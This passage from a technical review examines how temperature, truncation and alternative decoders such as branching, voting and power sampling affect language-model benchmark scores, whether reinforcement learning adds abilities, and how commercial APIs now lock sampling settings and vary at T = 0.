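or 13.5%. Even that makes the result look more surprising than it is, because the example was chosen after the answers were in. Suppose a question has a success rate of 2 in 1,024 at all twelve temperatures above zero. At least one of the twelve will then show no successes 82% of the time. A tester who looks through many such questions will find plenty that seem to be solvable at some temperatures and impossible at others.

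Zero successes in 1,024 attempts rule out only success rates above about 3 in 1,024, at the usual 95% level. On the two questions that Qwen3-4B solved only with pooling, it had no valid success in 13,312 attempts at T = 0.7, so its success rate at that temperature is probably below 1 in 4,400. If the model solved these questions dozens of times at other temperatures, T = 0.7 is a bad setting for them, but if it solved each only once or twice, the difference could still be luck.

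In both cases the model could still answer the question at T = 0.7, because without truncation every text has a positive probability at every temperature above zero. The evidence therefore supports only a claim about how many attempts a model needs. On another AIME 2025 question, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B needed about 128 attempts at T = 1.1 and 256 at T = 0.7 before success was practically certain. This twofold difference matters to someone paying for the attempts, but it would be odd to say that the model has the capability at one temperature and lacks it at the other.

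### Profiles of individual questions

Orly and colleagues measured temperature profiles in much more detail. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question, and around 10,000 for the harder programming questions, at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

They report that most of the rare profiles with more than one peak could have been noise. The fitting procedure forces every smoothed curve to have a single peak, so the evidence that a single peak is the rule has to come from how well these curves match the raw success rates. They also left out questions that a model never solved or whose success rate peaked below 1 in 1,000, since a curve fitted to so few successes means little. The finding therefore doesn't cover the hardest questions, where it would be most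 plausible that a question is solvable only at one temperature.

For each question, they define the efficient range as the temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its peak. This range was narrower for harder questions, with hardness measured at each question's best temperature. It narrowed only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in hardness reduced its width by roughly the same amount. On MATH-500, that amount was between 0.05 and 0.39 units of temperature, depending on the model.

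The temperatures that worked well also overlapped less among harder questions. One temperature was within the efficient range of every question in the easiest MATH-500 group, while the best single temperature for the hardest group was within the efficient range of between a third and two thirds of the questions.

Some of this narrowing may be an artifact, because a rare success moves a hard question's measured peak a lot, which can make its range look narrower than it is. Orly and colleagues tested for this when they repeated the analysis on Hi-ToM using min-p instead of temperature. They simulated questions with the same profile shape that differed only in difficulty, and noise alone made the harder questions' ranges look narrower. In the real min-p data, the ranges narrowed more than noise would explain in two of three experiments, but the loss of shared good settings was no greater than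 noise would produce. The temperature trends rest on more data per question, but without a similar simulation it is hard to say how much of them is real.

The average best temperature mostly rose with problem difficulty. Under the theory, more attempts favor higher temperatures only if this happens. On MATH-500, it rose for three models and fell for Qwen3-8B. The best shared temperature rose in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark as the number of attempts went from 1 to 1,024, and stayed the same in the other two. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, it was 0.3 for one attempt, 0.8 for 16, 0.9 for 256 and 1.0 for 1,024, which is close to the Codex pattern.

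The Hi-ToM results need more caution. Orly and colleagues kept only puzzles that a model solved less than 30% of the time at every temperature, and their grader took the first of the 15 options mentioned in a response as the model's answer. At its best temperature, Qwen3-0.6B was right 8.9% of the time on nearly the same set of puzzles, compared with 6.7% for random choice. A high temperature may help largely by spreading the model's guesses over more options, which makes a success more likely without improving its reasoning.

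### Mixing temperatures or tuning one

With complete profiles, one can calculate how any mixture of temperatures would perform with any number of attempts, because the chance that all attempts fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. Orly and colleagues used this to find the best mixture. It did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature for at least some numbers of attempts, but barely better than a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench questions solved in 512 attempts, not counting those they excluded. The even mix divides the attempts equally among all the temperatures tested.

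| Model | T = 0.6 | Even mix | Best single temperature | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 95.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 84.9 |

With the same number of attempts, spreading them evenly over the temperatures was no better than staying at 0.6, and for Qwen3-0.6B it was much worse. This makes it more likely that a good part of the 7.3 points came from the extra answers. The comparison doesn't directly refute Wu and colleagues' result, because the even mixes include temperatures up to 2 or 4.2, where the models often fail, while Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2. Results could also differ on the excluded questions.

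Orly and colleagues explain the small gain from mixing temperatures with a simple case. The model solves each of two questions 2% of the time at that question's best temperature, and never at the other's. Splitting 100 attempts equally between the two temperatures gives each question 50 useful attempts and a 64% chance of being solved. If the model solves each question 1.2% of the time at a temperature in between, all 100 attempts count for both questions, and each has a 70% chance of being solved. If that rate were only 0.6%, the chance would be 45%, and splitting would be better.

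Splitting attempts between two questions' peak temperatures works better than using one compromise temperature roughly when the compromise gives less than half the peak success rate, which is why the efficient range is defined by that fraction. The threshold is a little higher if each peak temperature also helps with the other question. For bell-shaped profiles, it is 61% of the peak rate. Most questions of similar difficulty have overlapping efficient ranges, so a compromise is usually good enough.

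A tuned temperature also works fairly well on other sets of questions. Orly and colleagues chose the best temperature for a whole benchmark and applied it to parts of that benchmark, such as one subject or one level of difficulty. The score was at least 10% below the best achievable one in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with four attempts or fewer.

### What a profile adds to a score

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B had almost the same average success rate at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.2. With more attempts, the two settings gave very different results.

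| Attempts | T = 0.1 | T = 1.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 57.1% | 50.1% |
| 16 | 67.4% | 79.9% | 76.1% |
| 512 | 75.4% | 95.6% | 91.3% |

Raising the temperature helps when the model gets many attempts, but a test with only one attempt would not show this. In the first row, scores hardly change between T = 0.1 and T = 1.2, and T = 2 scores 8 points lower than T = 0.1. At T = 0.1 the model nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on others, so extra attempts add little. At T = 1.2 many of those failures become occasional successes. With 512 attempts, even T = 2 scores 16 points higher than T = 0.1.

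The height of the peak in a question's profile is the model's success rate at the best temperature, and the profile's width shows how much the choice of temperature matters. Together, the profiles also determine pass@k for any number of independent attempts. They therefore describe a capability better than a single score does, especially on questions that the model rarely solves. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a question will almost always fail it on a test that allows one attempt, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 500 independent attempts.

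However, profiles depend on the other decoding settings. On the hard Hi-ToM puzzles at T = 2, Qwen3-0.6B succeeded in 1.8% of attempts without truncation and in 10.4% with a min-p of about 0.03, which was higher than its success rate at any temperature without truncation. Someone who saw only a profile measured without truncation would have concluded that the model could almost never solve these puzzles at T = 2.

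Experiments on repeated attempts also need a lot of computation. Sampling 1,500 answers at each of 16 temperatures means 24,000 answers per question, and Orly and colleagues used about 14,000 hours of GPU time in total. Even 1,500 answers per temperature are too few for the hardest questions. Telling a success rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% with 80% reliability takes about 24,000 answers at each of the two temperatures.

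## Experiments with other decoding procedures

Temperature and truncation change how a decoder picks the next token. A decoder can also try several openings, compare finished answers, or go back and rewrite part of a text. With these procedures, models have solved many problems that they failed under ordinary decoding, without any change to their weights. On some tests, they came close to the results of further training.

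### Branching on the first token

An early demonstration is *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). Wang and Zhou worked mainly with models that had only been pretrained, and gave them questions without asking them to reason or showing them worked examples. One question was the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60 without any working. The right answer is $64, because eight glasses cost $5 each and eight cost $3 each.

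Their decoder has three steps.

1. It takes the ten likeliest first tokens of the answer.
2. It continues from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete texts.
3. It measures the model's confidence in each final answer and outputs the text with the highest confidence.

The confidence measure, Δ, is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged over only the tokens of the final answer, such as the digits of "64". In the glasses problem, the greedy answer had a Δ of 0.029. The tenth most likely opening, "We", led to a step-by-step calculation that ended in $64 with a Δ of 0.994.

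The table shows the percentage of GSM8K word problems solved. The last three rows add a general request to reason step by step.

| Decoder | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over ten samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Branching, highest Δ | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Greedy, with request | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Vote over ten samples, with request | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Branching, Δ summed for each answer, with request | 48.4 | 87.0 |

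Ordinary sampling didn't elicit the reasoning. Mistral-7B solved 7.5% at T = 0.7 and 6.4% with top-p at 0.9, both below its greedy score, because it nearly always began with a direct answer. The results also depended on the rule for selecting one of the ten texts. On the first 100 questions, PaLM-2 Large got 72 right with selection by Δ but only 37 with selection by probability, fewer than the 44 it solved greedily.

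Wang and Zhou conclude that pretrained models can already reason and that greedy decoding hides this ability. The evidence is good for school word problems, which are a clear case of masking. The results on harder tasks were weaker. On the hardest arithmetic expressions, branching raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 0 to 16%. When the model had to track a coin through four possible flips, its score rose from 48 to 55%, but guessing would give about 50%. Correct chains of thought appeared mostly when a solution needed only one or two steps.

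The table also shows that a simple request improved PaLM-2 Large's results more than branching did, with a tenth of the compute. Instruction tuning has a similar effect, since it teaches models to write out their working without being asked. Branching added 15 points to the pretrained Mistral-7B but 7 to the instruction-tuned version. A follow-up, *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), reports that the most likely openings often lead to very similar wrong answers. Its decoder picks openings at more widely spaced ranks, then branches again where the model's confidence first dips.

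The voting rows use a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The decoder samples several chains of thought and outputs the most common final answer. Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't require anyone to recognize the right answer. When the right answer comes up in 40% of samples, a large enough vote is almost always right if no wrong answer comes up in more than 20%, but almost always wrong if one comes up in 45%. Voting would have failed on the glasses problem, because most of the ten texts gave $60.

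### Power sampling

Karan and Du's method, power sampling, revises a single answer as it is generated, whereas branching and voting generate complete answers and then choose among them. Power sampling aims to draw whole texts from the power distribution, which token-level temperature can't reproduce. Karan and Du found that a power of 4 worked best.

1. Write a block of 192 tokens by ordinary sampling at T = 0.25.
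2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and write a new version from there to the end of the block, again at T = 0.25.
3. Replace the old version with the new one with the probability given below, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. After ten such attempts at rewriting, add another block and repeat, up to 16 blocks.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

min{1, [P(new)^4 × Q(old)] / [P(old)^4 × Q(new)]}

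P is the probability of the whole text so far at T = 1. Q is the probability of writing the rewritten part at T = 0.25, and it corrects for that temperature already favoring some versions over others. The power distribution's sum over every possible text is the same for both versions, so it cancels out. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool in statistics. In the earlier example with A and B and a power of 2, the sampler always accepts a rewrite from the first token that changes an A text to the B text, and it accepts the reverse one time in three. In the long run it produces the B text 57% of the time, which is that text's probability under the power distribution.

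The rewriting takes much more computation than ordinary decoding. With N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and an answer of T tokens, the model generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens. The ratio was 8.84 on MATH-500, where answers averaged 679 tokens, and would be about 130 for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation by skipping blocks in which uncertainty was low for every token, and by starting rewrites just before uncertain tokens. This version ran up to 12.6 times faster with similar accuracy.

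Karan and Du compared power sampling with training the same models on MATH problems using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in percent for a single final answer.

| Test and model | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
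| MATH-500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored slightly lower than reinforcement learning for both Qwen models and slightly higher for Phi. Its answers were also more varied, and with several attempts per MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems with power sampling than after reinforcement learning.

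The strength of this result depends on the baseline temperature. Compared with sampling at T = 1, power sampling raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 25.2 points, or 87% of the 28.9 points that reinforcement learning adds. But lowering the temperature to 0.25 already adds 19.4 points with no extra computation. Compared with that baseline, power sampling adds 5.8 points and reinforcement learning 9.5, so the share falls to 61%. The programming results are even weaker evidence, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. It even lowered Phi's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating the trained Phi is weak evidence of how power sampling compares with what training can do.

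### Two replies

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, with newer models and with reinforcement learning on a larger set of mathematics problems. These are their MATH-500 results, in percent.

| Base model | Greedy | T = 0.6 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
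| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |

Power sampling improved all three models, but they still scored 10 to 11 points below the models trained with reinforcement learning. With sampling at T = 0.6 as the baseline, power sampling's gain was 18 to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. Qwen3-8B scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, 16.7% with power sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning. Switching from ordinary sampling to power sampling raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition, to 13.1%. This fits what Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019, since a sampler that favors probable text will also favor repetitive text.

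Part of the disagreement with Karan and Du may come from the length of the answers. Zhang and colleagues kept 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, so each rewrite presumably had to improve a much longer stretch of text. More rewrites might help but would take more compute.

In the second reply, Talwar and colleagues question whether power sampling works for the reason its inventors gave. At a power of 4, almost every rewrite the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepted made the text more probable, so the sampler was searching for probable texts rather than drawing fairly from the power distribution. A faster method that develops 64 partial texts in parallel had a similar problem, with only six distinct beginnings among its final texts.

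Talwar and colleagues then tried a simple search that generates 16 texts in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With this search, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 63.1% at T = 0.25 and 70.6% with the parallel sampler.

They tested whether the power distribution is a good target in itself by using the models they had trained to imitate it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the closer imitation beat low temperature by 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 5.9 on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, the differences were +1.9 and −0.2. They conclude that a faithful approximation helps only when the model already suits the task. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models, and most of the contrast between them is on GPQA, where 5.9 points is about 12 questions.

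As the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B got better at imitating the power distribution, its answers became too short to be useful. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, and raising that probability to a power makes the drop larger. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a hundred more tokens make a text about 38,000 times less probable, and a power of 4 increases this to about 2 × 10^18 times. The approximate samplers avoided the problem because they never came close to the power distribution.

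### Whether training adds abilities

Power sampling uses no information about which answers are right, so if it had matched reinforcement learning everywhere, that would have been strong evidence that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely. The main argument for that view comes from giving models repeated attempts at the same problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, mostly at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate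 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap at high numbers of attempts.

They conclude that reinforcement learning makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, while distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new ones. The comparison of Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B at pooled temperatures, described earlier, also suggested this.

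Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Like Wu and colleagues, they used a judge model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if the reasoning passed. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it disappeared on Minerva.

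The judge had only 8 billion weights, and with 1,024 attempts, one mistaken verdict can decide whether a question counts as solved. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each chain several times and comparing strict and lenient rules. Luck can't fully explain the base models' success, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Base models probably reach many of the same solutions, though simple pass@k exaggerates how many.

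Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's texts. On two AIME problems, the average probability per token was at the high end of the range for the base model's own texts. They infer that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's texts. This doesn't quite follow, because greedy output is also unusually probable, yet sampling hardly ever produces it.

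A different experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a better idea of what training changed. Their decoder runs Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version on the same text. It samples from the base model when both models have the same most likely next token, and otherwise uses the trained model's choice, which happens at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

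Every one of these hybrid answers began with "Alright". Forcing only that first word on the base model gave a success rate of 13.2%, which recovered about a third of the gain from training. Forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, so the exact share is uncertain, but a single first token again seems to matter, as it did for PaLM-2. The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. When the decoder used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the success rate was 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered the success rate to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary words.

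The hybrid answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens per answer. Even if the base model gave each of these a probability of 0.3, it would pick all 250 only once in about 10^131 attempts. But many of the replacements are probably harmless rewordings, and other texts lead to the same answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model 61.4%. So the base model can be extremely unlikely to produce the trained model's exact solutions and still reach most of the same final answers.

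This makes it hard to draw a line between adding an ability and making it more likely to show. The number of attempts a model needs is again what matters. Suppose a solution takes three unusual steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 1%. It finds the solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 73% of the time. Training has only made each step more likely, but the model now usually solves a problem that was practically out of its reach.

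A model learns nothing through GRPO from a problem it never solves, because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, and the differences are then all zero. Training on easier problems is one way to avoid this, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

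The evidence so far suggests that much of the gain on moderately hard problems comes from making existing solutions more reliable, and that training also teaches choices the model's own probabilities don't favor. The remaining gap of 10 to 11 points on MATH-500 is consistent with this, but it is only an upper estimate of what training added, because a better decoder might narrow it.

### When the decoder's work counts

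Power sampling, voting and branching on the first token compare drafts using only the model's own outputs and probabilities. This satisfies the limits on decoders proposed earlier, so it is fair to credit the success to the model's weights. Similarly, a person who writes several drafts and chooses the best one herself is using her own ability, but if an editor marks the mistakes, some of the credit goes to the editor.

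The decoder that borrows tokens is like the second case, because a better-trained model makes the decisive choices. Its 18.4% is evidence about what training changed, not a score for Qwen3-4B-Base. Forcing the word "Alright" falls between the two cases. It takes almost no computation and no second model, but the researchers knew which word to force only because they had seen the trained model's answers.

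Even when a result is credited to the model itself, a claim about what the model can do should include the amount of computation used. With the same weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 69.0% of MATH-500 normally and 74.8% when it can generate about nine times as many tokens. A fair comparison for power sampling also needs a method that uses a similar amount of computation, such as a vote over nine samples.

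The extra computation can also move into the weights. Tomihari and Sato proved that the power distribution is the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for its text. The training maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. The best possible model then gives each text y a probability proportional to

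P(y) × exp[ln P(y) / β] = P(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Setting β = 1/3 gives the power of 4 that Karan and Du used. A developer can therefore do the search once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) measured how well this works. A sampler that compared 16 candidates raised the untrained model's score by 12.4 points. After training on the power distribution, the model scored 11.6 points higher than the untrained model with a single generation, and adding the sampler again brought only 1.6 more. The training used no information about which answers were right, so the original weights arguably already contained what was needed. Before the training, however, a user who made only one ordinary attempt couldn't get that 11.6-point gain.

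## Which settings products allow and evaluations use

Most of the experiments described so far used models with public weights, which researchers can run with any decoder they like. Leading commercial models run on the developer's servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer decides which decoding settings a request may contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been reducing their customers' control over these settings.

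### Locked settings

In 2025 Anthropic let customers choose any temperature from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. It suggested values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions and values near 1 for creative work. Claude Opus 4.7 removed this choice in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The same restriction applied to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, high-volume work, released in October. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists all three parameters as ones to omit.

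Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the settings permitted for the previous version. A request may set the temperature to 1.0 or top-p to 0.99, but not both, and it can't use other values or top-k. So the product probably samples at a temperature of 1 with little or no truncation. A top-p of 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each step, while the 0.81 that Ippolito and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT in 2023 could remove up to 19%.

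Even when the reported temperature is 1.0, customers know only that the number stays the same. A developer can build a temperature into the output weights, as described earlier, and the server would still report 1.0.

OpenAI locked the settings of its reasoning models earlier. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because GPT-5 supports only the default value of 1. According to a user-made table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, which covers models up to GPT-5.2, reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters. GPT-5.2 accepted them when reasoning was off, which was its default setting.

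Newer models keep this arrangement, but reasoning can't be turned off for some of them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so their temperature and top-p are always locked. The same rule applies to log-probabilities, which would show the probability the model assigned to each token.

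When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* repeated the recommendation and added that earlier models had often benefited from tuning it. One likely reason for this advice is that models can get stuck in loops at low temperatures. Google has since deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and Google says that future generations will return an error for requests that include them.

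| Model | Can customers change temperature or top-p? |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, against Google's advice |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, the model ignores the values |

A model that ignores a setting is worse for an evaluator than one that rejects it. A temperature sweep on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting, would run without errors and show a flat success rate across temperatures. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model's success rate doesn't depend on temperature. A simple check is to ask for the first line of a story twenty times at T = 0 and twenty times at the default temperature. If the lines vary as much at T = 0 as at the default, the setting probably has no effect.

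Of the 205 models catalogued by Dai and Fan (2026), 147 (72%) still let users set both the temperature and a seed, while 33 offer no control over temperature and a further 25 accept no seed. But this count gives a small, little-used model the same weight as GPT-6 Astra. A missing seed is also less of a problem than a locked temperature, because evaluators can still estimate the success rate from repeated attempts, even though they can't reproduce a particular sampled answer.

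### Who supplies the random numbers

Anthropic also controls the random draw. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from several models, including Opus 4.7, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as Claude's. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* quotes the company's explanation that the watermarking decoder picks the next word using a key and the few words before it, instead of the arbitrary random number an ordinary decoder uses. Someone with the key can later check whether a text fits the choices Claude would have made.

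The watermark works by steering a random draw. At a low temperature, one token often has nearly all the probability, so the draw rarely changes the result, and greedy decoding uses no draw. This is presumably why text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts other settings, might not carry the watermark when a request changes them. Watermarking therefore gives a provider another reason to lock the settings, whether or not it was Anthropic's reason.

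It could also affect repeated attempts. If the key and the preceding words were the only inputs to the draw, a repeated question would get the same answer every time, and a hundred attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. Anthropic describes the picks as still random, so something presumably varies between requests. But the pass@k formula assumes that attempts are fully independent, and customers can't directly check whether they are. Anthropic reports that its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but these are not quite the same as success rates over many attempts.

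### Reasoning effort

The main control customers still have is reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. Fable 5.2 has five levels and defaults to "high". GPT-6.1 Sol also has five, from "low" to "max", and defaults to "medium". According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, effort is the control for thinking depth, response time and cost. Anthropic advises customers to run an "effort sweep" on their own evaluations, much as developers used to try several temperatures.

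Effort isn't a decoding setting in the sense used here. Temperature changes the scores after the model has computed them, using the same formula for every model. Effort changes how much the model writes before its answer, and so changes the text from which it computes the answer's probabilities. No public formula links an effort level to those probabilities, and a level's effect varies between models. At the same level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5, especially at the two highest levels.

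The defaults also differ between models. A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at "high" on Opus 5, "medium" on Opus 5.5 and "high" on Fable 5.2. An evaluator who tests all three at default settings therefore changes the effort level along with the model, and can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

Higher effort can also change how a model works on a task. In a coding product, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 at higher effort levels start subagents (separate agents working under the main one) to review its work, which Fable 5.1 hadn't done on the same tasks. The decoders in the previous section compared the model's drafts from outside, but here the model arranges the checking, and the customer may see only one final result. So the computation behind a single "attempt" can differ greatly between two effort levels.

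Effort also interacts with the limit on output length, because thinking tokens count toward that limit. A model can use it up before writing any answer, and an automatic grader will then mark the attempt as wrong. An instruction to answer without deliberating usually prevents this on Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A limit that was high enough for Fable 5.1 could therefore make Fable 5.2 look less capable.

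### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Where customers can still choose the temperature, many evaluators set it to 0 to try to get the same answer every time. Anthropic warned in 2025 that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0, and this is true of most services.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

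A language model computes its scores from sums with thousands of terms. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the processor divides up each sum, and therefore how the result is rounded. The scores for one request can then depend slightly on how busy the server is. Different processors also divide the sums differently, and number formats with fewer digits round more coarsely.

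With greedy decoding, these small errors matter only if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. If A has a score of 2.000 and B has 1.999, an error of 0.002 is enough to put B first. The model then generates the rest of its answer from a different text. Suppose this happens on average at one token in 10,000. Two short answers will almost always be identical, but two chains of thought of 10,254 tokens, the average length that Luo and Chen measured for Qwen3-32B, will be identical only 36% of the time.

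In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post for the company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He (2025) asked the large model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at T = 0 to tell him about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When He rewrote the server's operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change made the server slower. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

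Both birthplaces are correct, so different texts don't necessarily get different scores. But they can in mathematics, where Hochlehnert and colleagues saw an AIME score change with the hardware, and Potamitis and colleagues saw scores vary between runs at T = 0. Under greedy decoding, an idealized model's success rate on a question is exactly 0 or 1, but on a real server it can fall in between. A single run at T = 0 is therefore one draw from a distribution that is usually narrow but sometimes fairly wide.

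Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical answers at higher temperatures either. The sampler chooses each token by drawing a random number and checking which token's segment it falls in, and rounding errors slightly move the boundaries between segments. The same random number will usually still select the same token, but a long answer has many draws, and a single different token can change the rest of the text.

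### Settings in published evaluations

Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the settings used to evaluate 21 models and found temperatures ranging from 0 to 0.7. Temperature alone can noticeably change a small reasoning model's score, so some of the differences between published scores may come from the settings. Finding out how much would require running the models again.

Some evaluators use the developer's recommended settings, as Luo and Chen did with Qwen3-32B. Others apply one setting to every model, such as the T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 that Yue and colleagues mostly used, or greedy decoding, which is common among evaluators who want repeatable results. Still others use a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for the rest, a convention some papers take from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

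Locked models don't fit the last two conventions. Evaluators can't run GPT-6 Astra at temperature 0 or 0.6, so a comparison that includes it has to mix temperatures or run every other model at 1 as well. And a paper that reports running all models at T = 0 is wrong if one of them silently ignored the setting.

It has also become difficult to divide models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones. GPT-6.1 Terra can be either, depending on the effort level. With reasoning off, it can run at the conventional temperature of 0, but with reasoning on, it can't run at 0.6. A comparison of Terra with and without reasoning would then also compare two temperatures, unless the evaluator used the default temperature of 1 for both.

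Temperature alone doesn't fully describe how a model samples, because the result also depends on the truncation rules and the order of the steps. A paper that gives temperature and top-p but doesn't name the software leaves that order unspecified.

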